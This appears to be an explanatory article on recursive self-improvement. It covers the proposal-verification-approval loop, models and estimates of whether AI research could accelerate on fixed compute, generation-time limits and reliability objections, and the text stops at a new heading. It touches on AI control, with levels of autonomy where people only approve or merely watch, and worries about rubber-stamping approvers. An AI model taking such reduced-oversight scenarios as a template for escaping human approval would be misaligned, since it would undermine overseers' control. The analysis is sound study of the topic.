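# Recursive self-improvement with only occasional human approval

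## What the scenario says, one step at a time

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps make a better AI system, which is then better at making the next one. In one forecast based on this idea, a system first makes itself more reliable or more capable over repeated rounds, using a fixed amount of computing power. Its developers then run the same method at a far larger scale. Throughout, people do little more than occasionally look at results and approve them. If each round brings faster progress than the last, until AI far exceeds human ability, the process is an intelligence explosion. In a software intelligence explosion, all the progress comes from better algorithms, data and training methods, without additional computer chips.

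The argument behind the forecast is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some retellings drop that condition, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) includes it when quoting the passage. Good started from a machine that already outclasses every human designer, and he left open how much better each machine would be than the last, how long the design would take and what resources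 it would use. The modern scenario starts with a less capable system, one that does some parts of AI research well, and its outcome depends on those open points.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was writing about AI by 2001, with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and perhaps coining it. He imagined a "seed AI", a program that understands and modifies itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains that the key requirement was for the program to get better at improving itself, not just at performing tasks. The idea does not require a single program that edits its own code, though. The present-day scenario looks more like the research arrangement described in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which consists of AI agents,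 people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure.

### One generation

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a language model sits inside a controller. The controller is an ordinary program that writes the prompts, collects the model's candidate answers, checks them and decides whether to try again. A generation is one full round of the loop, from one version of the whole system to its improved successor.

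The system first proposes a change to something that affects how well it works: the prompts, the notes and skills it stores between tasks, the controller's code, or the model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets. A change to the training data or recipe affects the weights through a new round of training. The system then carries out its proposal by writing the code, generating the data or training a new copy of the model.

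The system then tests every candidate on the same budget, say eight chips for one hour. Without a fixed budget, a candidate that trained for two hours might score higher without containing any better idea. A verifier scores the result. It can be anything that gives a score automatically, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model. If the candidate beats the best score so far, the system keeps the change; otherwise it goes back to the previous version. Verifiers differ a great deal in strictness. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* recounts that the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, would rewrite its own code only after formally proving that the rewrite was an improvement. According to Zhang and colleagues, working systems use measured scores instead of proofs.

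A person then accepts or rejects the change that survived. This judgement is an approval signal, which means that a person accepts or rejects a result or a proposed step without saying how to do the work. If the person accepts the change, the process becomes recursive because the improved system starts the next generation. An agent that edits a file until its tests pass has improved the file, but *Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that the next task still starts with the same agent.

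Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs a small version of the loop every time it releases a model. Its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes the test. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so it is weak evidence of how fast real training runs could be. The test includes proposal, implementation, testing and selection, but it lacks the loop's last step because the faster code does not become part of Claude.

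Reliability, the probability that a system completes a given task correctly, determines how far such a loop gets on its own. If a generation takes a hundred steps and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, all hundred succeed only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, they all succeed 90 percent of the time. A good verifier lowers the reliability needed, because the system can try again after a failure. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, 22 independent attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success, which the verifier then identifies.

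All those attempts take computing power. Sunehag calls success through many attempts "grind" and contrasts it with "grasp", which a system has more of when it reaches the same result with less work. A system whose success rate rose from one in ten to one in two would need two attempts on average instead of ten. It could then finish five times as much work on the same chips without learning to do anything new, which is one reason the scenario can begin with an improvement in reliability alone.

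A related measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Anthropic cites a horizon of about four minutes on software tasks for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. At a 50 percent success rate, about half of attempts at twelve-hour tasks still fail, so a loop of such tasks needs a way to catch the failures.

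### Fixed compute and the jump in scale

The loop uses computing power, or compute, in three ways. Training compute is used to build a model, inference compute to run it, and experiment compute to test research ideas. The same chips can be used for all three. Fixed compute means the total does not grow from one generation to the next, although the system or its owners may divide it differently.

Under that condition, progress has to come from using the chips better. A compute multiplier is an algorithmic improvement, stated as the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same result. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's example on his blog. If a model takes 100 units of compute to train, a fourfold multiplier reduces that to 25, or lets the same 100 units train a model that would have needed 400. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained,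 so in this example it rises from 100 to 400 while the number of chips stays the same. The factors can become large over several years. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

More efficient algorithms can also increase the number of AI researchers. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes a passage in which Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett imagine AI researchers working with a fixed amount of compute. The AI researchers look for better versions of their own algorithms, which let the same chips run more AI researchers, and the larger group then looks for further improvements.

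The scenario has a second step because small tests use much less compute than full training runs. If a trial uses a thousandth of the compute of a full run, a laboratory can try a thousand ideas with the same compute as one full run, then train at full size with the method that did best. This assumes that the method that works best at small size will also work best at large size. Forethought, a research organisation, estimated in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that training a new leading model takes about three months, and adjustments after training take much less. A person's approval matters most at this step, because one approval commits as much compute as a thousand trials.

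A large training run can keep to the rule of fixed compute if the laboratory moves chips from experiments to training, since the total stays the same. If the laboratory buys more chips for the run, that round mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the hardware, and only the rounds before and after it can show what the method does by itself.

### Six claims in one

The scenario bundles several claims that people tend to accept or reject together:

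1. The loop closes. Improvements from one generation make the system better at producing the next.
2. It keeps going. Late generations still find improvements worth having.
3. It speeds up. Each generation brings faster progress than the one before.
4. It works on fixed compute.
5. It survives scaling up. A method that wins on small budgets also wins on large ones.
6. It needs only approval from people.

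Simple arithmetic shows how the first three steps differ. Suppose the first generation makes a system 10 percent better and each later gain is half the one before. The loop closes every time, yet the total gain never passes about 21 percent. Suppose instead that every generation adds 10 percent and takes three months. The loop then keeps going and growth is exponential, but it does not speed up in the relevant sense, because the percentage gain per year stays constant. To speed up, the percentage gains must grow or the generations must get shorter. If each generation took a tenth less time than the one before, infinitely many would in theory fit into thirty months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical extreme, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time, whereas Forethought uses the term for any feedback loop that makes AI progress very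 fast. The pattern real research would follow depends on whether new ideas get harder to find faster than the systems get better at finding them.

The fourth claim can fail while the third holds. Sunehag points out that progress can accelerate in calendar time even when each comparable improvement takes more total work, as long as resources grow faster than the work required. Forethought adds that AI could also design better chips and eventually build chip factories, so an explosion might follow even if software improvements alone couldn't cause one. Neither case would fulfill a forecast that assumes fixed compute.

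Anthropic reported a small example of the fifth claim in April 2026. Claude agents had worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers took a week to close about 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, while the agents closed 97 percent. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

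The sixth claim is independent of the others. Favaro and Clark describe a possible future in which AI does most of the development and productivity keeps compounding, while people still choose the research directions. The loop would be fast, and people would be doing much more than approving. Progress could also slow down even if AI took over the whole research process, a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues raise against Good's "unquestionably".

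### One phrase, several meanings

Much of the public argument about whether recursive self-improvement has begun is about what the phrase means. In a July 2026 note, two researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, sorted the current uses. They wrote that everyone agrees the term refers to feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models. For some, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, any such feedback counts. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark require a fully autonomous system that designs and develops its own successor. The METR researchers stopped using the term for technical purposes.

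These meanings differ enough that "it has been happening for years" and "it has not happened yet" can both be true. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, takes the first position in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), because people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Favaro and Clark take the second. Clark has used both senses. Cunningham quotes a June 2026 newsletter in which Clark separates a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding increase in AI laboratories' productivity.

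Other writers focus more on what improves than on how much people do. Zhang and colleagues borrow a scale from Roman Yampolskiy. Its lowest level is self-modification, which changes code without necessarily making it better. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. Strong recursive self-improvement makes the system better at improving. Sunehag makes the strong version measurable in principle by requiring each successor to make a comparable further improvement with less work.

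Cunningham and colleagues replace "recursive self-improvement" with "self-sustaining acceleration", which occurs when AI systems are enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities while human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay constant. This is close to claims three and four combined. Using "recursive self-improvement" in the wide sense does no harm as long as the further conditions are stated separately.

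### Where people stand in the loop

"With little human involvement" is just as elastic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the useful demand that anyone who describes such a loop specify both the degree of human involvement and its location. Human-factors researchers have graded automation for decades, beginning, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts, with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for undersea machines under remote control. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that is left for the user. Their roles match the rungs of a research loop roughly:

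| What people do | What one generation looks like | Nearest role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Do the work | A researcher has the idea and tests it; the AI system helps on request | Operator |
| Set the method | A researcher says what to change and how to test it; the system carries this out | Collaborator |
| Set the goal | A researcher names a target; the system chooses and runs the experiments | Consultant |
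| Approve results | The system also picks its targets; a person accepts or rejects what it brings | Approver |
| Nothing | The system adopts its own successor; a person can at most watch and switch it off | Observer |

Moving between the upper rungs resembles advancing in a career. A new employee at Anthropic might be told to fix a broken export button. A more experienced one hears that the network slows down under heavy load and has to work out how to investigate. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Favaro and Clark place Claude in the middle because, in engineering, people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, told Der Spiegel (2026) that a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would break that down into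 smaller tasks itself. He did not think current models could do this.

The scenario is at the fourth level of autonomy, where the human is what Feng and colleagues call an approver. An approver steps in only when the agent cannot proceed alone, such as when it lacks a password or needs sign-off on a consequential action. Feng and colleagues worry that a disengaged approver will rubber-stamp requests. In a research loop, approval could be required before a test, after the verifier has scored it, or only before a large training run. One project can also operate at two levels, with nobody present during thousands of small trials and a committee meeting before an expensive one.

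Feng and colleagues regard an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, because a developer can make even a very capable agent ask before each action. They separately propose a way to measure how much help an agent needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, it tries again with a person who may only approve or reject, then with one who may also give advice, and so on down the levels until it passes. By this test, a loop needs only approval if it fails alone but passes when a person can approve or reject.

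## The case that self-improvement would accelerate without extra computing power

Some people expect self-improvement to accelerate on fixed compute because they think AI systems would get better at research faster than new ideas get harder to find, at least for a while. Since 2013, they have gone from supporting this view with historical comparisons to expressing it as an equation with one number that researchers can try to estimate.

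### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for how much additional thinking an AI system gains by using its thinking to get faster computers or better algorithms. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team brought to a self-sustaining reaction in Chicago in December 1942. The key number was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes.

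The output grew that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. Counting only the immediate neutrons, k was 0.9946. If k had been 1.0006 from those neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same return per round can therefore produce very different speeds, depending on how long a round takes.

Yudkowsky sketched three possibilities for AI, depending on the value of k. If k is below 1, each further gain in performance would take exponentially more work, and self-improvement would eventually stop. If k is just above 1, AI would behave like the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and growth would speed up gradually as machines took over more of the work. If k is well above 1, the first system that could profitably use its intelligence to improve itself would get far ahead of all others.

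His argument for explosive growth began with evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence did not seem to need exponentially growing effort. He added that people gained a great deal from agriculture, science and computers but could never use those gains to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic algorithms. An AI system could do the equivalent of all three, so its growth curve should be steeper than the human one.

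This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a single lineage, and Yudkowsky called his summary of the evolutionary record "incredibly oversimplified". Human history also can't show what returns an upgraded brain would have produced, since nobody ever had one. Yudkowsky asked for formal return-on-investment curves that historical data could contradict, and economists already had a suitable equation for software.

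### The model

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson model software progress on fixed hardware, starting when AI can do every task in AI research. In their simplified example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the number of papers needed for a doubling triples each time, from two to six to 18, the second doubling takes three months and the third takes four and a half, so progress slows. If the number rises by only half each time, from two to three to four and a half, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and the whole infinite series takes eight months.

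The general version needs two symbols. Let A be the level of the software and E the research effort going into it. Then:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the software level halves the growth that a given amount of effort produces. The exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other.

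As long as people do the research, E depends on hiring, and if hiring stops, growth slows down as A rises. Once AI does all the research on fixed compute, E rises in proportion to A, as it did in the toy version. Putting A in place of E gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with A only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

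If β is 1 and λ is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together take about 7.7 times as long as the first. With a first doubling of six months, the model reaches infinity in just under four years. If λ is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so the eleventh takes four times as long as the first. If λ is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. Nobody in this debate expects software to improve infinitely, since physical limits must eventually push r down to zero. The claim is only that progress could accelerate for a long time first.

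The weakest step is the assumption that effort is proportional to the software level. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in their September 2026 review of the evidence, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, that this holds directly when better software reduces the computing power a model needs to run. When better software makes a model more capable instead, someone has to decide how many extra researchers the smarter model is worth. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case assuming proportionality understates the feedback.

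The formula also shows how past data can be relevant to a future without human researchers. When effort and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, the added effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. This means r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Researchers can estimate that ratio in any field that has records of both research effort and efficiency.

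### Estimates of r

Most of the estimates that Eth and Davidson collected come from the research group Epoch AI. The best data are on image recognition, where Epoch compared the number of researchers with the compute needed to train a system to a given level of performance. It found a central value of 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th-percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
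| Image recognition, training efficiency | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last row is Eth and Davidson's own rough calculation. Algorithms for large problems became about 28 percent more efficient per year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 percent per year. They advise being especially skeptical of the result.

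Language models are not among these fields. The paper puts r for AI software at about 1 to 4, after allowing for improvements that the efficiency data leave out, such as new capabilities and better use of models after training. But all the data come from years when hardware was growing quickly, so some of the progress may have come from running more and larger experiments each year. For a loop on fixed hardware, the paper lowers the range to 0.5 to 2.

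Chan and colleagues report later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes a fizzle. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the different people who published papers in each subfield. This count misses people in neighbouring fields whose work helped, which skews the estimates if those fields were growing at a different speed. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested the underlying formula on industries growing by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would involve growth of tens of percent or far more.

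Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to work out the value for fixed compute step by step in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They began with 1.4 from image recognition:

- They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes models more capable.
- They raised it to 4 for improvements made after training, such as better prompting and better use of tools.
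- They lowered it to 3, because the compute for experiments would stop growing.
- They lowered it to 1.7, because researchers would no longer have new hardware scales to explore, where easy discoveries may be waiting.
- They subtracted another 0.5 for the easy discoveries that people and weaker AI systems will have used up by 2030.

That leaves an estimate for r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and a probability of about 60 percent that r is above 1. The reasoning is open and each step is sensible, but the steps are large compared with how far the estimate is above 1. Without the adjustment for improvements after training, for example, the same calculation gives about 0.8, which would mean that progress slows down instead of accelerating. The data make acceleration on fixed compute a serious possibility, perhaps somewhat more likely than not, but they don't support a firmer conclusion.

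### How quick and how big

Software could improve quickly even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that full automation shortens the software doubling time to one month. With r at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about thirtyfold within a year. Leading systems improve at roughly that pace today with the help of new hardware. With r at 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

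The jump to one-month doublings comes from the size of the AI workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do a day of human work. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, which could easily be wrong at first.

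Davidson and Houlden built these considerations into a simulation. It starts when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It then computes successive software doublings from three main inputs.

The initial speed-up is the factor by which software progress accelerates on the day this workforce arrives. The workforce supplies 900 times as much thinking, but progress rises by much less because parallel researchers get in each other's way and the compute for experiments stays the same. The paper's formula gives a factor of about 15, and small surveys of AI researchers gave factors of 10 to 28. The paper uses a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. By its measure, software had recently been doubling about every three months, so at the median the first doubling takes about eleven days.

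Returns to research effort, r, determine whether later doublings get shorter or longer.

How long this can go on depends on how far software is from its limits. Davidson and Houlden lower r by the same amount with every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit. To estimate that limit, they start with human learning, which takes roughly 10^24 calculations over a lifetime. They suppose that the first fully automated researcher needs 10^28, which leaves four factors of ten to gain, or between two and six allowing for uncertainty. They add four to ten more for improvements on human learning, such as better teaching material and freedom from the brain's physical constraints. The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. They acknowledge a fair amount of guesswork in these estimates. The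 largest efficiency gain that Epoch had documented was two factors of ten, over three years.

After many runs with inputs drawn from these ranges, they report the following probabilities:

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The first ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model, came three years after that. The "years" in the table count progress from both software and hardware. Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent progress, so making three years of overall progress through software alone would take six years' worth of software progress at the recent rate.

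The headline figure of about 60 percent depends mainly on the initial speed-up, and the feedback loop adds little to it. If progress simply continued at its new speed after the workforce arrived, six years of software progress in one year would need a speed-up of at least 6, and about 60 percent of the estimated range for the initial speed-up lies above that. The loop makes a clear difference over four months. At constant speed, six years of software progress in that time would need an eighteenfold speed-up, which has a probability of about 20 percent, while the simulation, which includes the loop, gives about 40 percent.

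The loop contributes so little over a year partly because progress accelerates only slightly in this simulation. r determines whether doublings get shorter, but how much shorter they get also depends on λ. Davidson and Houlden assume a λ of 0.3, which means that doubling the number of AI researchers on fixed compute raises the pace of progress by only about 23 percent. With r at 1.2, each doubling then takes 97 percent as long as the one before, compared with 87 percent in the example above, where λ was 1.2.

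Chan and colleagues project much faster acceleration from a similar r. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas growth economists usually assume that it less than doubles the rate. With the same r but Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.3, the tenfold acceleration takes about six years. Governments and laboratories would want to know how quickly progress would accelerate, which depends on more than whether r is above 1.

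Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress could easily average more than three times its recent speed over a year and might exceed ten times. They rule out thirty times unless someone finds a fundamentally new approach. Progress at these speeds would still be far slower than some earlier writers thought possible, who imagined the transition taking days or weeks. Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

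### The time each generation takes

The smooth equation behind all these results implicitly assumes that every small improvement immediately starts helping to find the next one. In practice, an improvement has to go through a development cycle before it can help. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) worked out what changes when progress comes in separate generations that each take time.

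He was interested in the most extreme outcome, a mathematical singularity, where capability passes every finite level before some fixed date. A finite number of finite gains adds up to a finite total, so a singularity needs infinitely many generations before that date. This is possible only if the lengths of the generations have a finite sum.

A singularity, in the sense of infinitely many generations in a finite time, requires the generations to shorten quickly enough. If they last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a month and so on, the whole infinite series fits into a single month. But if the first takes one month, the second half a month, the third a third of a month and so on, the total 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. It takes more than 12,000 of these generations to fill ten months, and by then each lasts less than four minutes. The sum still eventually passes any date, so only finitely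 many generations fit before a given day and there is no singularity.

Larger gains per generation can't make up for generations that shorten too slowly. Ord compares two imaginary systems. In the first, the nth generation has length 1/n and multiplies capability by two raised to the power of its current level. Despite this extremely fast growth, the system never reaches a singularity. In the second, the nth generation is slightly shorter, with length 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to capability. This system reaches a singularity because its generation lengths have a finite sum while its gains add up without limit.

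The earlier example, in which all doublings fit into 7.7 times the length of the first, therefore holds only if generations also get shorter as the doublings speed up. If every generation takes six months, doubling times can still shrink towards zero, provided each generation brings enough doublings. Growth would then be faster than exponential, but capability would be finite on every date.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generations of AI systems could become arbitrarily short. An AI system can rewrite the program around a model in seconds, but designing a better pretraining method takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Quick changes like this affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects them to stop yielding improvements unless the slow parts change too. He thinks the most plausible path is that progress accelerates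 as AI replaces people and generations get shorter, then settles into a steep but steady exponential when they can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a compatible result with different equations. He defines a reproduction number, like an epidemic's, that compares how strongly an improvement feeds back into research with how fast research gets harder. When the number is above 1, improvements amplify each other. But however much research a laboratory does, an improvement can't grow by more than a factor of that number in each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, growth is at most 44 percent a year. He also finds that a system can cross the threshold well before anyone notices faster progress, and that progress can be fast without crossing it.

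This weakens the case for an explosion only by removing the infinity, which few people believed in. Eth and Davidson had already considered training time, and they suggest using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a laboratory can cut its runs to a third of their length and still use ten times as much effective compute. When Davidson and Houlden added this to their simulation, the probabilities hardly changed. Their explosion ends at a ceiling, so the time per generation has to fall a lot but never has to reach zero. It does have to keep falling for as long as progress accelerates, and nobody has shown how far it can fall.

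Ord stresses that failing to reach a singularity would not make the process safe, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. He also warns against treating a few months of rising growth rates as proof of an explosion, because what happens later depends on returns and generation times that nobody has yet observed. A model's time horizon could also go to infinity simply because the model had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. In a scenario that starts with better reliability, observers could easily mistake this for an explosion.

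### How close the loop is now

The models discussed so far apply to a time when AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues examine how strong the loop is while people still do much of the research. In this loop, a small gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI models more capable, the more capable models add to research effort, and the added effort produces further gains in efficiency. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of these three responses is above 1.

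They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling effective compute has added about 4.5 points. For the returns to research they use a value of 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the condition to hold, each additional point on the index must then raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

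The comparison with experience uses the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if all of that gain came with those 16 points, productivity would have risen by 9 percent per point. In the earlier model, this means that a 1 percent gain in software efficiency now increases research effort by roughly 0.6 percent, compared with 1 percent in a fully automated laboratory.

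The gap between the 9 percent estimate and the 15 percent threshold is smaller than the uncertainty about either number. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, which by the same arithmetic would be 2 to 4 percent per point. But the threshold may also be too high. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has algorithmic efficiency rising tenfold per year across all of AI development. If that is right and research inputs still only triple, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the loop may already have crossed it.

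They are more confident that the return per point has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 added far more to research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Crossing the threshold might speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose two processes each account for half of a model's training cost and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the cost of that process, the total falls by only half, and then progress stops. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where results are easy to check, as in making existing code run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. Abilities that matter outside AI research might not improve any faster.

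The September review by Chan and colleagues similarly judges that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion and that newer systems are "likely approaching that threshold". They rely on Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't a second measurement, and Eth and Davidson are among the review's authors. The review is more useful for its grading of the evidence on each obstacle. Chan and colleagues think that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, though the data are limited. They call the evidence on compute mixed and expect shortages of training data to matter much more in some fields than in others. They have only indirect evidence, mostly from theory, on tasks that resist automation, and no direct evidence on long training runs, which determine how long a generation takes for the most capable models.

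## The case that such self-improvement is far off

Most people who think a self-sustaining loop is distant accept that AI already helps to improve AI. But they expect other shortages to delay the loop, such as a lack of reliable work, good ideas or real-world feedback. Several wrote before the AI results of 2026, which have weakened some of their arguments more than others.

### Reliability

Engineers can often build something very reliable out of unreliable parts, and cheaply. Suppose an algorithm answers a yes-or-no question correctly two times in three. If someone runs it many times and goes with the majority, the chance of a wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of runs. A standard bound is:

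chance that the majority is wrong ≤ e^(−n/18)

Here n is the number of independent runs. With 125 runs the bound guarantees an error rate below 0.1 percent, and an exact calculation shows that 81 are enough.

Neural networks become more reliable only slowly as developers scale them up, because the error rate falls as a power of compute smaller than one. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of compute, cutting it from one third to 0.1 percent, a factor of about 333, takes 333 squared, or about 110,000, times the compute.

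| Target error rate | Independent runs that guarantee it | Compute needed if error falls as its square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83 | 1,100 times |
| 0.1% | 125 | 110,000 times |
| 0.01% | 166 | 11 million times |

According to an argument from ChatGPT's early days, AI would reach 99.9 percent reliability on its existing tasks only after it could do things 10 or 100 times more impressive.

Reliability matters so much because a research loop strings many steps together. In the earlier example, a hundred steps needed 99.9 percent reliability each to have a 90 percent chance of all succeeding, and a thousand steps would need 99.99 percent each. A job ten times as long therefore needs a tenth of the error rate per step, which takes a hundred times the compute on the square-root assumption. A loop on fixed compute could only achieve that through a hundredfold gain in efficiency.

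A model's time horizon at a 50 percent success rate is much longer than the tasks it can complete reliably. Anthropic cites a horizon of twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If a model with that horizon were equally likely to go wrong in any minute of a task, it would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of just under four hours and 90 percent of the time on tasks of under two hours. For 99 percent, the tasks would have to take about ten minutes, and for 99.9 percent, about one minute. Real tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which makes the horizons at high success rates even shorter. But the same assumption also supports the optimists, because doubling a model's time horizon roughly halves its failure rate on any short task. The fast growth in horizons therefore already includes growth in reliability.

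Running the network many times and taking a majority vote reduces errors exponentially only if the errors are independent, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If a model always fails on the same third of the questions, voting does not help. If it gives the same wrong answer to a question 60 percent of the time, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, 2026) likewise argues that a majority vote among coding agents can beat the best single agent only if the agents fail on different tasks.

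The best reply is that people are not very reliable either. They get important things right by noticing when they are unsure, working harder when the stakes are high, trying several approaches and asking colleagues to look for mistakes. An AI system could do all of this, which would make its success rate on a single unaided attempt matter less. The counterargument was that checking also takes compute, and that nobody knew how to make an AI system's failures exponentially rarer by using more of it on each answer.

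Some of this exchange is now out of date. Chatbots once spent about the same computation on a joke as on a medical question, but today's reasoning models vary the amount. Checking has helped AI most in mathematics. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that in the autumn of 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each, in 88 hours. A system can work for that long only if it catches most of its mistakes or can recover from them.

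The argument still applies where checking is slow or unreliable. A test suite can reject broken code in seconds, but no quick test can show that a research direction will produce useful results in two years. Many of the most important decisions in AI research are similarly hard to test quickly.

### Lossy self-improvement

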